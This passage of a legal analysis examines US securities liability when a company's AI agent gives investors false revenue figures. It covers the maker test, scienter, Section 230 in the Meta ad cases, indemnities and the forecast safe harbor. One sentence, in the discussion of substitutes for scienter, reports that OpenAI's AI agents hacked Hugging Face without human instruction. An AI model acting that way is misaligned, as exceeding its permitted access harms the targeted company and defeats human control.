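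Attribution also supports treating Larkfield as the maker, since the answer appears under its name on its website. If Larkfield did not make the statement, it is hard to see who did, because Rule 10b-5 applies to a "person" and software is not one. This argument might not be enough by itself, since Langevoort warns that strictly textual judges may accept even absurd results. Breyer warned that, if managers fooled an innocent board, the majority's rule might mean that no one had made a materially false statement. But the majority identified the trust as the maker without considering what the trust's board knew.

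The remark about hosting doesn't help Larkfield much. It concerned finished documents that a separate legal entity had filed in its own name, while Larkfield's agent answers on Larkfield's behalf. The remark would better help a company whose website displays an outside news service's AI summaries under that service's name. If such a summary misstated a figure, the news service would be the maker of the error, though an accurate quotation from an executive would remain the executive's statement.

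Individual officers are probably not the makers of answers that an agent gives in the company's name, because they didn't approve the answers and no one attributes the answers to them. But when an agent speaks in an executive's cloned voice, as on Klarna's telephone line, callers will naturally attribute its answers to the executive. A court might then treat the executive as the maker if the executive also had real control over the line. There is little law on this even for human speakers. Langevoort lists informal corporate publicity among the questions *Janus* left open, because no rule establishes who has authority over it, as securities law does for filing a prospectus.

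In *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, Choudhuri argues that a system built around identifiable decision-makers is poorly suited to AI that acts without discernible human intent. She proposes a sliding scale of liability based on what a company uses the AI for, how autonomous the AI is and how closely people supervise it. Issuers that let autonomous AI prepare the registration statement for a share offering without meaningful safeguards would be strictly liable. If AI only helped to draft routine disclosures under close supervision, investors would still have to prove scienter.

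Her criticism is stronger for scienter than for the maker test, because the person who switched on the AI agent is usually easy to identify. Strict liability for registration statements would also change less than it seems to, because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 already makes the issuer liable for material errors in them, regardless of fault.

### People who spread a false statement

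Someone who didn't legally make a false statement may still have committed fraud, under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019). Francis Lorenzo directed investment banking at a small brokerage firm that was selling $15 million of debt for a company called Waste2Energy. In early October 2009, Waste2Energy disclosed that its intellectual property was worthless and that its total assets had been $370,552. Lorenzo knew this, but on October 14 he sent prospective investors two emails saying that the company had $10 million in "confirmed assets". His boss had supplied and approved the text.

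The appeals court held that Lorenzo's boss was the maker of the statements, and the Supreme Court did not revisit that point. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that Lorenzo had violated subsection (a) of Rule 10b-5, which forbids schemes to defraud, and subsection (c), which forbids acts that operate as a fraud. Neither subsection contains the word "make". The SEC had fined Lorenzo $15,000 and barred him from the industry for life. Thomas argued in dissent that the decision eviscerated the distinction in *Janus*, since Lorenzo had only pasted his boss's text into two emails.

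Suppose a Larkfield employee knows the $230 million figure is false and emails the agent's answer to fund managers to prop up the share price. The employee didn't make the statement but has done much the same as Lorenzo. If the employee only learns of the error and leaves the agent running, the case is harder, because Lorenzo sent the emails himself and invited the recipients to call him. The Court also said liability would typically be inappropriate for someone like a mailroom clerk. A supplier is closer to the clerk than to Lorenzo if its servers relay Larkfield's answers and nobody at the supplier knows they are false.

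Choudhuri believes that AI "fits squarely" within this kind of liability because it can spread deceptive information widely. The liability does apply to people who use an AI agent to spread something they know is false, but it does not obviously cover an agent's unintended error, because the decision in *Lorenzo* depended on intent to defraud.

### Control persons, and aiders and abettors

Investors can also try to hold executives liable under section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. That section makes a person who controls a violator liable too, unless that person acted in good faith and did not directly or indirectly induce the violation. According to Langevoort, courts judge control more by practical power than by formal authority, and their decisions on the good-faith defense are not entirely consistent.

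At Larkfield, the chief executive would be the obvious target. Investors might also sue the head of investor relations if that person could decide what the agent discussed. Having tested the agent before launch and acted on complaints would presumably help with the good-faith defense. An executive who had read several transcripts with invented figures and done nothing would be in a much worse position.

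Section 20(a) applies only if someone else has committed the underlying violation. The AI agent can't be that violator because it isn't a person, so investors can't hold Larkfield liable as the agent's "controller." They must first prove that Larkfield itself violated Rule 10b-5, including scienter, and only then can they use Section 20(a) against its executives.

Section 20(b) may cover an executive who deliberately uses the agent to deceive. The section forbids doing through another person what would be unlawful to do directly. Suppose an executive secretly puts the $230 million figure into the agent's source documents. Larkfield counts as the other person because it is a legal entity, which the agent is not. Langevoort doubts that the section works well for official filings, since only the issuer can make them. That objection is weaker for a chat answer, because the executive could have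 told the investor the same lie by telephone. The Court in *Janus* left the section's scope open, and whether private investors can sue under it is also unclear.

Under section 20(e), the SEC can pursue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a violator. Private investors can't sue such aiders and abettors under Rule 10b-5. But as the US Supreme Court pointed out in *Lorenzo*, there must be a primary violator to assist. The SEC might therefore be unable to pursue a supplier for aiding and abetting even if it knew that its chatbot regularly invented revenue figures, hid this from Larkfield and kept the service running. If Larkfield was honestly unaware of the problem, it may have committed no fraud for the supplier to aid.

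The SEC could also use section 17(a) of the Securities Act. One of its clauses forbids obtaining money or property "by means of" an untrue statement when offering or selling securities. The clause doesn't require the defendant to have made the statement, and negligence can be enough. Langevoort regards this as the SEC's most direct way around *Janus*. It would be useful if Larkfield were selling new shares while its agent exaggerated revenue, and much less so if investors were only trading existing shares with one another.

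### Suppliers and the Meta cases

The management company in *Janus* is the party most like a chatbot supplier. It had far more influence over the trust than a software firm would have over Larkfield, and it was deeply involved in the prospectuses, but it did not legally make the statements in them. A supplier that lets Larkfield choose the sources, set the limits and switch the agent off should be even less likely to count as the maker of the agent's statements. So should the developer of the underlying language model, which may not know that Larkfield exists.

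The US cases that come closest to testing an AI supplier's liability for false investment claims concern Meta's advertising tools. All of them involve Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. A service loses this protection if it is partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

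Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, brought the first case against Meta after scammers used his likeness in Facebook advertisements for bogus cryptocurrency investments. In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the suit. Stempel reported in *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest's US lawsuit* that Forrest could try to prove Meta had been negligent in allowing the ads. Forrest claimed that Meta's tools mixed and matched the advertisers' material and used generative AI to produce the versions most likely to attract viewers. According to B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026), Pitts found in August 2026 that Meta had destroyed essential data or allowed its erasure.

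*Bouck v. Meta* involved larger losses. Ads on Facebook and Instagram falsely showed well-known financial figures promoting investment groups. One featured Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist, and promised returns of 30% to 40% a day. People who clicked on the ads ended up in WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told them to buy shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The price rose from $5.32 on January 21, 2025 to $7.90 on January 29. Meanwhile, the scammers' partners were selling 240 million shares. When the market learned of this on January 30, the price fell to 15 cents, and the investors say they lost more than $300 million.

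In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defense. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling, including its description of Advantage+ Creative, the most important Meta tool in the case. The tool uses generative AI to write new versions of an ad's text and alter its images. When a Reuters journalist tested it by asking for an ad about making 10% weekly returns, it added a pitch about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck" with a "proven system". Seeborg wrote that the journalist had not suggested that language and that "it was all Meta". The investors alleged that the scammers had used Meta's tools to run at least 86 variations of the Subramanian ad.

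On the same day, Seeborg reached the opposite result in *Suddeth v. Meta*. Financial professionals sued because scammers had used their identities in similar ads, including ads for a stock that lost about 90% of its value within minutes in July 2025. They alleged that Meta's systems had shown the ads to the people most likely to respond. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026) describes this targeting as protected by Section 230 because it helped distribute content that the scammers alone had created. The court dismissed the complaint but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it.

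At this early stage, when a judge assumes that the allegations are true, Meta lost its Section 230 protection because it allegedly wrote part of an ad, not because it targeted the ad. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who analyzed *Bouck*, think that a generative tool should count as neutral because it works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest. That seems a weak reason to protect it, because Section 230 covers information from somebody else, and a sentence that the advertiser neither wrote nor requested comes at least partly from the tool. The supplier of an investor chatbot would likewise have trouble using Section 230 as a defense for a figure that its chatbot invented.

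Although Meta lost Section 230 protection, it won dismissal of *Bouck* in June 2026 on a different ground, the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA). SLUSA bars large class actions under state law that allege misrepresentations in connection with buying or selling nationally traded securities. Congress passed it because investors were suing under state law to avoid strict new federal requirements for fraud complaints. The investors in *Bouck* argued that SLUSA did not apply because the ads had never mentioned the stock. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026) rejected this argument because either the fake endorsements mattered to the decision to buy, and SLUSA applied, or they did not, and the investors had no claim. Seeborg left the investors free to sue again under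 federal securities law.

In July, another judge in the same district followed this reasoning and dismissed two similar suits against Meta, according to Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. Investors have appealed, apparently from those dismissals (Mealey's, *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta*, 2026).

SLUSA would be less of an obstacle for the single investor who asked Larkfield's agent about revenue. It covers only group suits, generally those on behalf of more than 50 people, so this investor could still sue Larkfield or its supplier under state law. Suing the supplier for negligence would be difficult, because courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. In March, Seeborg decided that this rule did not bar the negligence claim in *Bouck*, but The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that he was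 right under California law.

### Could a supplier's AI make the supplier the maker?

The June dismissal left open a federal claim that Meta itself made the statements in the ads. Law professor Seth Oranburg had already proposed such a claim in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026). He starts from the remark in *Janus* that merely hosting a document is not enough to be its maker. He argues that a platform may be the maker of an investment ad if the platform's generative AI has ultimate authority over the ad's assembled content. Oranburg wrote in April 2026 that no court had yet addressed this argument, and none appears to have accepted it since.

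The argument that Meta made the statement is most plausible for tools that assemble a different ad for each viewer. Scammers using these tools may never have seen a particular combination of text and image, in which case only Meta's system selected it. Meta's terms also reserve the right to reject any ad for any reason, which gives it some control over whether the ad appears.

But *Janus* rejected the idea that whoever creates a statement is its maker. Seeborg called the AI-written text "the creation of Meta", which helps a plaintiff under Section 230 because that law does not shield a company from liability for content it creates. Under Rule 10b-5, Meta would look more like a speechwriter, who drafts a statement without being its maker. Meta had the right to reject ads, as any newspaper does, but the scammers chose the fraud, paid for the campaign and decided to run it. At least one of the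 ads came from an account called "AI Investment", not from Meta.

Goldman, a law professor who writes often about Section 230, expects that the *Bouck* plaintiffs won't try a federal securities claim because the pleading requirements are so demanding. He thinks it would be "difficult or impossible" to hold Meta liable under one. Baran and colleagues point out that treating a platform as an ad's creator could matter a great deal in other fields, since a company can be directly liable for false advertising under federal trademark law without intending to deceive anyone. Under Rule 10b-5, by contrast, even the maker of a statement must have scienter.

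Oranburg's argument is also weaker against investor-chatbot suppliers than against Meta. Meta both supplied the AI and ran the platform where its output appeared. Larkfield's supplier provides only the software, and Larkfield decides to use it to speak to investors. If whoever deploys an AI publicly has authority over its words, Larkfield would have that authority. A supplier is more likely to be the maker of a statement when it runs a chatbot under its own name that answers questions about unrelated companies.

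### Contracts and insurance

Even if Larkfield is the only maker, it may not have to bear the whole loss. It can negotiate an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover certain losses, or sue the supplier for breach of contract if the chatbot fails to work as promised. The investor, who never signed the contract, can still collect from Larkfield either way.

The contract may shift little of the loss to the supplier. Software suppliers commonly disclaim the accuracy of AI output and cap their liability at about a year's fees. If Larkfield pays $60,000 a year for its chatbot and settles with investors for $20 million, it could recover at most $60,000 under such a cap, or 0.3% of the settlement. Standard terms can also be one-sided. In *Suddeth*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Meta's terms imposed many duties on advertisers but did not commit Meta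 to do anything specific about fraudulent ads.

Larkfield would have a better chance if it negotiated a higher cap for errors that the supplier causes, such as an update that disables a block on discussing unreleased results. It would also need the right to obtain logs, or it may be unable to prove whose fault an error was. Without such terms, federal law offers little help. A defendant in a Rule 10b-5 case can seek contribution from others liable for the same violation, but a supplier that neither made the statement nor knowingly spread it has probably not violated the rule.

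An indemnity also becomes less reliable as the indemnified party's conduct gets worse. US courts have refused to enforce indemnities for people who knowingly violated the securities laws, reasoning that indemnity would give people less reason to obey those laws. An honest company with a faulty chatbot should have less trouble enforcing an indemnity, though a court might still hesitate if it found the company reckless.

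The larger sums are likely to come from directors' and officers' insurance. These policies typically pay to defend and settle securities suits against executives, and many also cover the company's own liability in those suits. They usually don't cover regulators' fines. Some insurers began offering broad exclusions for AI-related claims in 2025, so a company that lets an agent answer investors should check whether its policy has one. Policies also exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a final court judgment. That exclusion seldom takes effect because most securities class actions are dismissed or settled.

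## Whose knowledge counts if no person knew the statement was false?

A fraud claim under Rule 10b-5 requires a person who knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and whose state of mind a court will attribute to the company. If nobody at Larkfield knew the agent would give the $230 million figure, the claim will probably fail unless somebody was reckless to let the agent answer at all. Other securities laws require only negligence, or no fault, but they mostly apply when a company is selling securities. Forecasts get extra protection, which is strongest when no executive has seen the forecast.

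### What a fraud plaintiff must show

The recklessness that counts as scienter is much worse than carelessness. In *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.*, Judge Posner (2008) quoted a popular definition, "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" despite a danger that the defendant knew about or could not have missed. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, calls this "severe recklessness" and holds that even inexcusable negligence is not enough.

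Since 1995, investors' complaints have had to set out facts supporting a "strong inference" of scienter, usually before the investors can see any of the company's internal documents. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. In version A, Larkfield's innocent explanation is that chatbots make up figures, which a judge will find easy to believe.

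No single person knew that the statement was false. The finance staff knew the true revenue figure, but that doesn't help the investor much because they didn't know that the agent was giving someone a different one. The investor relations staff knew that the agent was answering questions, but perhaps not what revenue had been.

### How appeals courts find a company's state of mind

In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), shareholders accused a software company of misrepresenting its products and its financial performance. The Fifth Circuit considered only the knowledge of officials who made or issued a statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or wording for it, not the combined knowledge of all INSpire's employees. Larkfield's agent supplied the wording in version A, but software isn't an official and has no state of mind. If an employee deliberately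 put the $230 million figure into the agent's source documents, that employee's knowledge would count.

Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit, took a similar approach and gave an example very close to version A. A clerk accidentally overstates a company's earnings, and the chief executive repeats the figure in good faith. The company has no scienter, even if the chief executive carelessly missed the mistake. In Posner's next example, an employee hides an embezzlement, knowing this will cause the company to overstate its assets to investors. The company still isn't guilty of fraud, because the embezzler wasn't acting to further the company's goals. By the same reasoning, Larkfield would probably lack scienter if an employee corrupted the agent's documents to sell his own shares at a higher price, but it could be liable if he did it to help Larkfield.

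The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states, counts the knowledge of more people. In *In re Omnicare, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2014), it included the person who issued the statement, anyone who helped prepare, review or approve it, and directors and senior managers who ratified or tolerated a misstatement after its release. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had assured investors that it obeyed the law. The employees whose knowledge was in dispute worked in internal audit and compliance and knew of false reimbursement claims, according to Orrick's *Circuits Split on When to Impute Employees' Knowledge to Corporation*. Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit Adopts a Middle Ground Formulation* (2014) says the court had previously been uncertain about "how high in the hierarchy" the guilty person had to be.

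That last group could be important for AI agents because investor chatbots usually keep transcripts. Suppose a Larkfield vice president reads the $230 million answer on April 15 and does nothing. Under *Omnicare*, her knowledge could count against the company even though she had no part in the answer. Under *Southland*, it probably wouldn't count for the April 14 answer, though leaving the agent running might make her responsible for the next answer.

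The Sixth Circuit has since narrowed its rule. An executive at the cable manufacturer General Cable knew in January 2012 of theft and inventory errors in Brazil but did not report them to the parent company until September. Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit* (2016) explains that the court attributed his knowledge to the company but not his state of mind, because he made no public misstatement himself. Read literally, this rule would hurt Larkfield's investor, because no individual makes an AI agent's statements.

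In the law firm Miller Canfield's account of *Omnicare*, the Eleventh Circuit sides with the Fifth, while the Second, Seventh and Ninth take a third approach. Much of that approach concerns what investors must allege at the start of a lawsuit, not what they must eventually prove.

### Inferring knowledge from a glaring falsehood

Investors can sometimes get past the first stage of a lawsuit without naming the person who lied. Tellabs made equipment for fiber-optic networks, and its chief executive told investors that demand for its main product was holding up. According to the complaint, Tellabs's largest customer had just halved its orders, and the company was shipping customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of units they had not requested. Judge Posner thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that none of the senior managers involved in the statements knew they were false.

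He gave a hypothetical example in which General Motors announces that it sold one million SUVs in a year when it sold none. A court could infer scienter without knowing who wrote the announcement, because officials who knew the company well must have approved such a dramatic claim.

The Second Circuit's *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc.* (2008) adopted this reasoning but dismissed the complaint. A pension fund had bought about $450,000 of bonds backed by loans on manufactured homes. Dynex later disclosed that it had understated repossession rates by about 34%. The court agreed that investors need not plead scienter against a named officer. Their complaint must still support a strong inference that someone whose intent the law attributes to the company had scienter, and they must prove this at trial. The pension fund had pointed only to raw data, not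 to any report that would have shown Dynex's statements to be false.

Posner's inference doesn't work for AI agents, because it depends on a person having approved the statement. If a carmaker's chatbot reported a million sales instead of zero, the obvious explanation would be a malfunction, and a larger error might help the company's defense. But if Larkfield had put $230 million in its April 28 press release, a judge could easily infer that someone who approved the release knew the figure was false.

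A pattern of errors would be better evidence than a single large error. Random mistakes should sometimes make a company look worse than it is, so if fifty of the agent's answers were wrong and all fifty made Larkfield look better than it was, investors could plausibly argue that someone had told the agent to be optimistic or had noticed the pattern and done nothing.

Some lawyers would let courts combine what different people know, an idea called collective scienter. This would solve the investor's problem in version A if Larkfield were treated as knowing both the true revenue and what its agent was telling people. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, and two other business groups objected in their brief in *Teamsters Local 445 v. Dynex Capital* that this would bring back corporate liability for negligence. The objection is strong because large companies hold scattered facts that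 contradict something they have announced, and most of these contradictions are accidents.

But if courts require one person to have had the guilty state of mind, a company benefits from keeping its speakers ignorant. An AI agent separates the speaker from the people who know the facts more completely than any public relations department could. Immer, in a student note on the split among the courts, suggests a compromise that would let courts combine the states of mind of key decision-makers only. A court might then combine the knowledge of a finance chief who knew the figures with that of an investor relations head who knew the agent was unreliable.

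### When switching on the agent is itself reckless

Even under the narrow rule, a person's decision to let the agent talk to investors could be reckless. No appeals court appears to have ruled on this theory for an AI agent. *Southland* contains a hint of it in a footnote, which cites a 1985 ruling in a case against Warner Communications. The judge wrote that investors could "arguably" win by showing that management had "recklessly failed to set up a procedure" for giving the market correct information. This is weak support because he was approving a settlement, not deciding who should win.

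The common knowledge that chatbots make mistakes is unlikely to be enough to show recklessness, because human employees make mistakes too, and letting them answer the telephone isn't usually considered reckless. What Larkfield knew about its own agent should count for much more.

Suppose Larkfield tests the agent on 1,000 questions before launch and finds false financial figures in 40 of the answers. If 500 investors then ask one question each every month, Larkfield should expect about 20 of them to receive a false figure each month. Launching the agent knowing that it would mislead somebody more than once every two days looks reckless, especially if Larkfield could easily have blocked questions about unreleased results. This is so even though Larkfield could say that each answer had a 96% chance of being right, so it had no reason to doubt the one about the first quarter. With one false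 answer in 100,000, Larkfield would expect to mislead one investor about every 17 years, and this argument for recklessness would fail.

A company that never tests its agent has no test results to explain, which could tempt managers not to test. The legal definition limits this tactic because it covers dangers too obvious to miss. Posner also warned that someone who knows of facts that signal a risk can't ignore them and then plead ignorance. Larkfield's small print about errors may hurt the company here because it shows that Larkfield knew of the danger.

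Some questions are also riskier than others. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explained that models can be accurate about well-known subjects but may fall back on a "best guess" about subjects that appear rarely in their training data. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still have no public information to draw on when asked about a minor company's unreleased quarterly results, so an honest agent can only decline to answer.

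Investors would have difficulty getting evidence. *Dynex* requires them to identify specific reports that contradicted the company's statements. The obvious ones are test results, complaints and transcripts, but Larkfield holds these and usually doesn't have to hand them over until the lawsuit has survived a motion to dismiss. Until then, an investor would need a former employee willing to talk, or screenshots collected from other people.

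### Meta's automated ad review

One judge has refused to accept ignorance as a defense from a company that left the checking to software. The ruling came in March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*, where investors accused Meta of aiding and abetting scammers' fraud. California law requires actual knowledge for aiding and abetting, which is a higher standard than recklessness. Meta argued that knowing about scams in general did not amount to knowing about this one.

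Judge Seeborg agreed with that as a general rule but thought these ads were an exception because they were "facially ridiculous". One offered free stock tips with daily returns three to four times the average annual return on US shares. If such an ad had passed Meta's review, a jury could infer that Meta knew it was fraudulent. Meta replied that software reviewed the ads. Seeborg called this "confounding" and wrote that Meta couldn't plead ignorance "because it tasked some software program with doing the first pass". He thought Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked Meta's AI tool to write the ad.

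Goldman criticizes this as a superficial answer to the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. He argues that if Seeborg instead meant that Meta was willfully blind, he should have explained why handing the review to software deserves condemnation. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) adds that the ruling penalizes Meta for having automated review instead of none. The post also raises a problem for the victims, since it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably have relied on the ads if they were so ridiculous.

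These criticisms are mostly right. Seeborg was sensibly concerned that a company shouldn't be better off for replacing a reviewer who would have noticed the fraud with a program that didn't. But that is an argument about how much care Meta should have taken, and he used it to find actual knowledge. He was also deciding only whether the complaint could proceed, and the later dismissal on other grounds left his reasoning untested.

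Larkfield's $230 million figure isn't ridiculous on its face, so even a human reviewer would have needed the true figure to spot the error. The *Bouck* remark would be more dangerous for Larkfield if it had a program that checked the agent's answers against its accounts, and the answer went out even though the program had flagged the figure. Under *Southland*, Larkfield would still lack scienter until a person saw the warning or recklessly ignored it, but under Seeborg's approach the warning alone might be enough.

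### Claims that require less than fraud

| Claim | Who can bring it | Fault required | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | SEC and investors | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Any purchase or sale of securities |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | SEC | Negligence | Offers and sales of securities |
| Section 11 | Buyers of the registered securities | None, if the defendant is the issuer | The registration statement |
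| Section 12(a)(2) | Buyers in a public offering | Negligence, which the seller must disprove | The prospectus and related oral statements |

In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court established that the SEC can base some claims on negligence. Peter Aaron supervised salespeople at a brokerage, two of whom falsely told customers that a lawn-care company was about to make a small car. The company's lawyer complained to Aaron, who did little more than pass the complaint along. The Court held that the SEC had to prove scienter under Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a)(1), which forbids schemes to defraud. The SEC did not have to prove scienter under section 17(a)(2), which forbids obtaining money through untrue statements, or section 17(a)(3), which forbids practices that operate as a fraud on buyers.

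Aaron's conduct resembles a likely failure with AI agents. For example, an investor might tell Larkfield that its chatbot is giving out wrong figures, and the head of investor relations might forward the email to the supplier but leave the chatbot running. If Larkfield is selling shares at the time, the SEC could call this negligent. Most courts don't let private investors sue under section 17(a).

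Section 11 would cover a false figure that an AI drafting tool put in the registration statement, but not an answer in a chat window.

Section 12(a)(2) suits cases involving AI agents better. A seller that used a false prospectus or oral statement in a public offering must prove that it didn't know the statement was false and couldn't have found out with reasonable care. Otherwise the buyer can return the securities and get the money back with interest. If Larkfield were offering new shares in April, a court might well treat the agent's written answer as a kind of prospectus. Larkfield would have to produce its test records and explain why it had let the agent discuss revenue. The investor in version A can't use this claim, because Larkfield isn't offering shares.

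State of mind can still matter in these claims when the statement is an opinion. Robbins Geller's *Sixth Circuit Holds that Statements of Opinion Need Not be Knowingly False* describes a 2013 Sixth Circuit ruling, also involving Omnicare, that allowed section 11 suits over claims of legal compliance without proof that the company knew they were false. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2015. It held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. An AI agent that writes "we believe our contracts are lawful" has no belief of its own, so a court would have to ask whether the company's managers held that view, or whether they had any basis for it.

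### Forecasts and the safe harbor

In version C, the agent forecasts 12% revenue growth. Congress created a safe harbor for such statements in 1995 so that investors couldn't sue for fraud whenever an honest forecast turned out wrong. The provision, section 78u-5 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, covers revenue projections by companies that file regular public reports. It also covers people acting for those companies, but only if they are officers, directors or employees, which an AI agent is not. To use the safe harbor, Larkfield must therefore treat the forecast as its own statement, so it can hardly also argue that it wasn't the maker.

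Larkfield could rely on warnings if it identified the forecast as forward-looking and listed important factors that could make the result differ from the forecast, such as the loss of a large customer. The small print about possible errors does neither. On the telephone, the agent could give a short warning and refer the caller to a written document with the details. A company could program an agent to do this every time, more reliably than most executives would.

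But the statute offers Larkfield a second defense, which doesn't require warnings. An investor who sues a company over a forecast must prove that an executive officer made or approved it, and that this officer actually knew it was false or misleading. Recklessness isn't enough. Nobody approved the 12% forecast, so Larkfield should win on this ground even if the agent had no basis for the number.

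Unreviewed AI forecasts therefore get more protection than reviewed ones. The advantage is limited, because a finance chief who approves a forecast in good faith doesn't make the company liable either, and one who knows the forecast is false should stop it. The more realistic drawback of review is that investors who sue can try to show that the executive who approved the forecast had seen bad sales figures, whereas an unreviewed forecast gives them no such person to accuse.

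The company has the same protection when a junior employee issues an unapproved forecast. But an employee who knew the forecast was false could be personally liable, whereas with an AI agent there may be nobody to sue.

Investors could argue for a broader definition of approval. An executive who approved the agent presumably didn't approve each of its answers, and she couldn't have known that a sentence not yet written would be false. But if she had approved a source document containing a 12% growth target that she knew was unattainable, a court could reasonably treat the agent's repetition of that target as a forecast she had approved.

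The safe harbor doesn't protect forecasts in initial public offerings, tender offers or financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules, and issuers of penny stock can't use it. For three years after certain criminal convictions or government orders concerning securities fraud, a company also loses protection for forecasts about its business, unless the SEC makes an exception. If the SEC ordered Larkfield to stop violating the antifraud laws after an incident with its agent, the agent's later forecasts could lose protection.

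The safe harbor also doesn't cover statements about the present or the past. Posner held that Tellabs's description of sales as "still going strong" was partly a claim about current sales, and that the safe harbor didn't protect that part. If Larkfield's agent had written that revenue would grow by 12% "after a record first quarter", an investor could still sue over the claim of a record quarter. The safe harbor doesn't protect Version A either, because the quarter had ended two weeks before the agent answered.

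Finally, the protection applies only in private suits under the federal securities laws. The SEC can still bring a case over a forecast with no basis, and an individual investor might sue under state law. The protection also doesn't cover companies that don't file public reports. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder whose unsupervised AI agents prepare an investor pitch with glowing forecasts of revenue growth. Kolt says that whether the pitch agent has committed fraudulent misrepresentation depends on the facts and on unsettled questions about responsibility. A founder who presents the slides in person, knowing that nobody has checked the forecasts, might be reckless and would not be protected by the safe harbor.

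### Proposed substitutes for scienter

Some lawyers think the law needs a substitute for scienter. Joseph Hall, a partner at Davis Polk, argues that securities law depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why", as quoted in the firm's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026). After OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without human instruction, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything could replace scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. According to Davis Polk's summary of the last article in his series, he wants Congress to act promptly so that regulators don't have to work out the rules through enforcement cases. The problem is at least as serious in criminal law, where scienter usually separates innocent from wrongful conduct, as PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (2025)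 points out.

A court could look to the programmer's knowledge. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange had caused a seller's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange canceled the trades and argued that the seller had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. The majority of Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known from when he wrote the software until the trades, and concluded that he had not known of any mistake.

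This worked because the program was deterministic (the same inputs always produced the same outputs) and because its programmer was also a director of the company. A language model has thousands of contributors, and none of them chose the words that Larkfield's investor read. If the test were what the programmers knew, the result would nearly always be that nobody knew the statement was false.

The Australian law professor Elise Bant proposes looking at the company's systems instead. Under her theory of "systems intentionality", a company reveals its intentions through the policies and practices it adopts and keeps. If Larkfield instructs its agent to give a confident figure even when it has no source, the resulting falsehoods reflect how Larkfield chose to operate. The theory suits AI agents well because their instructions and settings are usually on record. It works less well for a real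 accident, such as one wrong number from a carefully designed system, though an error becomes harder to call an accident if Larkfield has seen it repeatedly and left the system unchanged.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that, because AI has no intentions, its conduct should be judged by the objective standard of what a reasonable person would have done. They would hold the people and companies that build or use the AI responsible. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

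Version A is an example of what they have in mind. If an investor relations officer had invented a revenue figure of $230 million and given it to an investor, a court would easily find the officer reckless, and probably Larkfield too. When the agent does the same thing, that recklessness is missing. But courts can't adopt an objective standard for Rule 10b-5. The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that the underlying statute doesn't cover negligence, so Congress would have to change the statute.

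Henderson and colleagues are more cautious. They oppose both broad liability for AI companies and broad immunity, including the de facto immunity that results when plaintiffs can't meet existing legal tests. They want the law to encourage specific technical improvements. For investor chatbots, that could mean comparing designs. An agent that can only quote from filings may be less useful than one that composes its own answers, but it has much less opportunity to invent a figure. A company that chose the riskier design could have to explain why.

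One objection to any rule that makes a company pay when no person is guilty is that the money comes from shareholders. If Larkfield has 10 million shares and pays $20 million, the cost is $2 a share, even for shareholders who never used the chatbot. Investors who bought because of the false figure and still hold their shares help pay their own compensation. The SEC acknowledged the problem in 2006, when it listed possible harm to shareholders among the factors it would weigh before fining a company.

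When an executive has lied, the SEC can pursue the executive. When an AI agent makes an error, there may be no such person to pursue, so the objection is stronger. But shareholders also benefit when a company saves money by replacing staff with an agent, and managers who never have to account for the agent's mistakes will spend too little on preventing them. The objection is strongest against large fines and much weaker against repaying the misled investor's losses, because without repayment that investor would bear the whole cost of Larkfield's decision to use the agent.

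## When is something an AI agent says material?

An AI agent's answer is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. The same test applies whether software or a person wrote the answer, and however many people read it. The $230 million figure in version A would almost certainly be material. AI agents raise harder questions about reliance and loss, which a private investor must prove separately.

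### The "total mix" and the 5% rule of thumb

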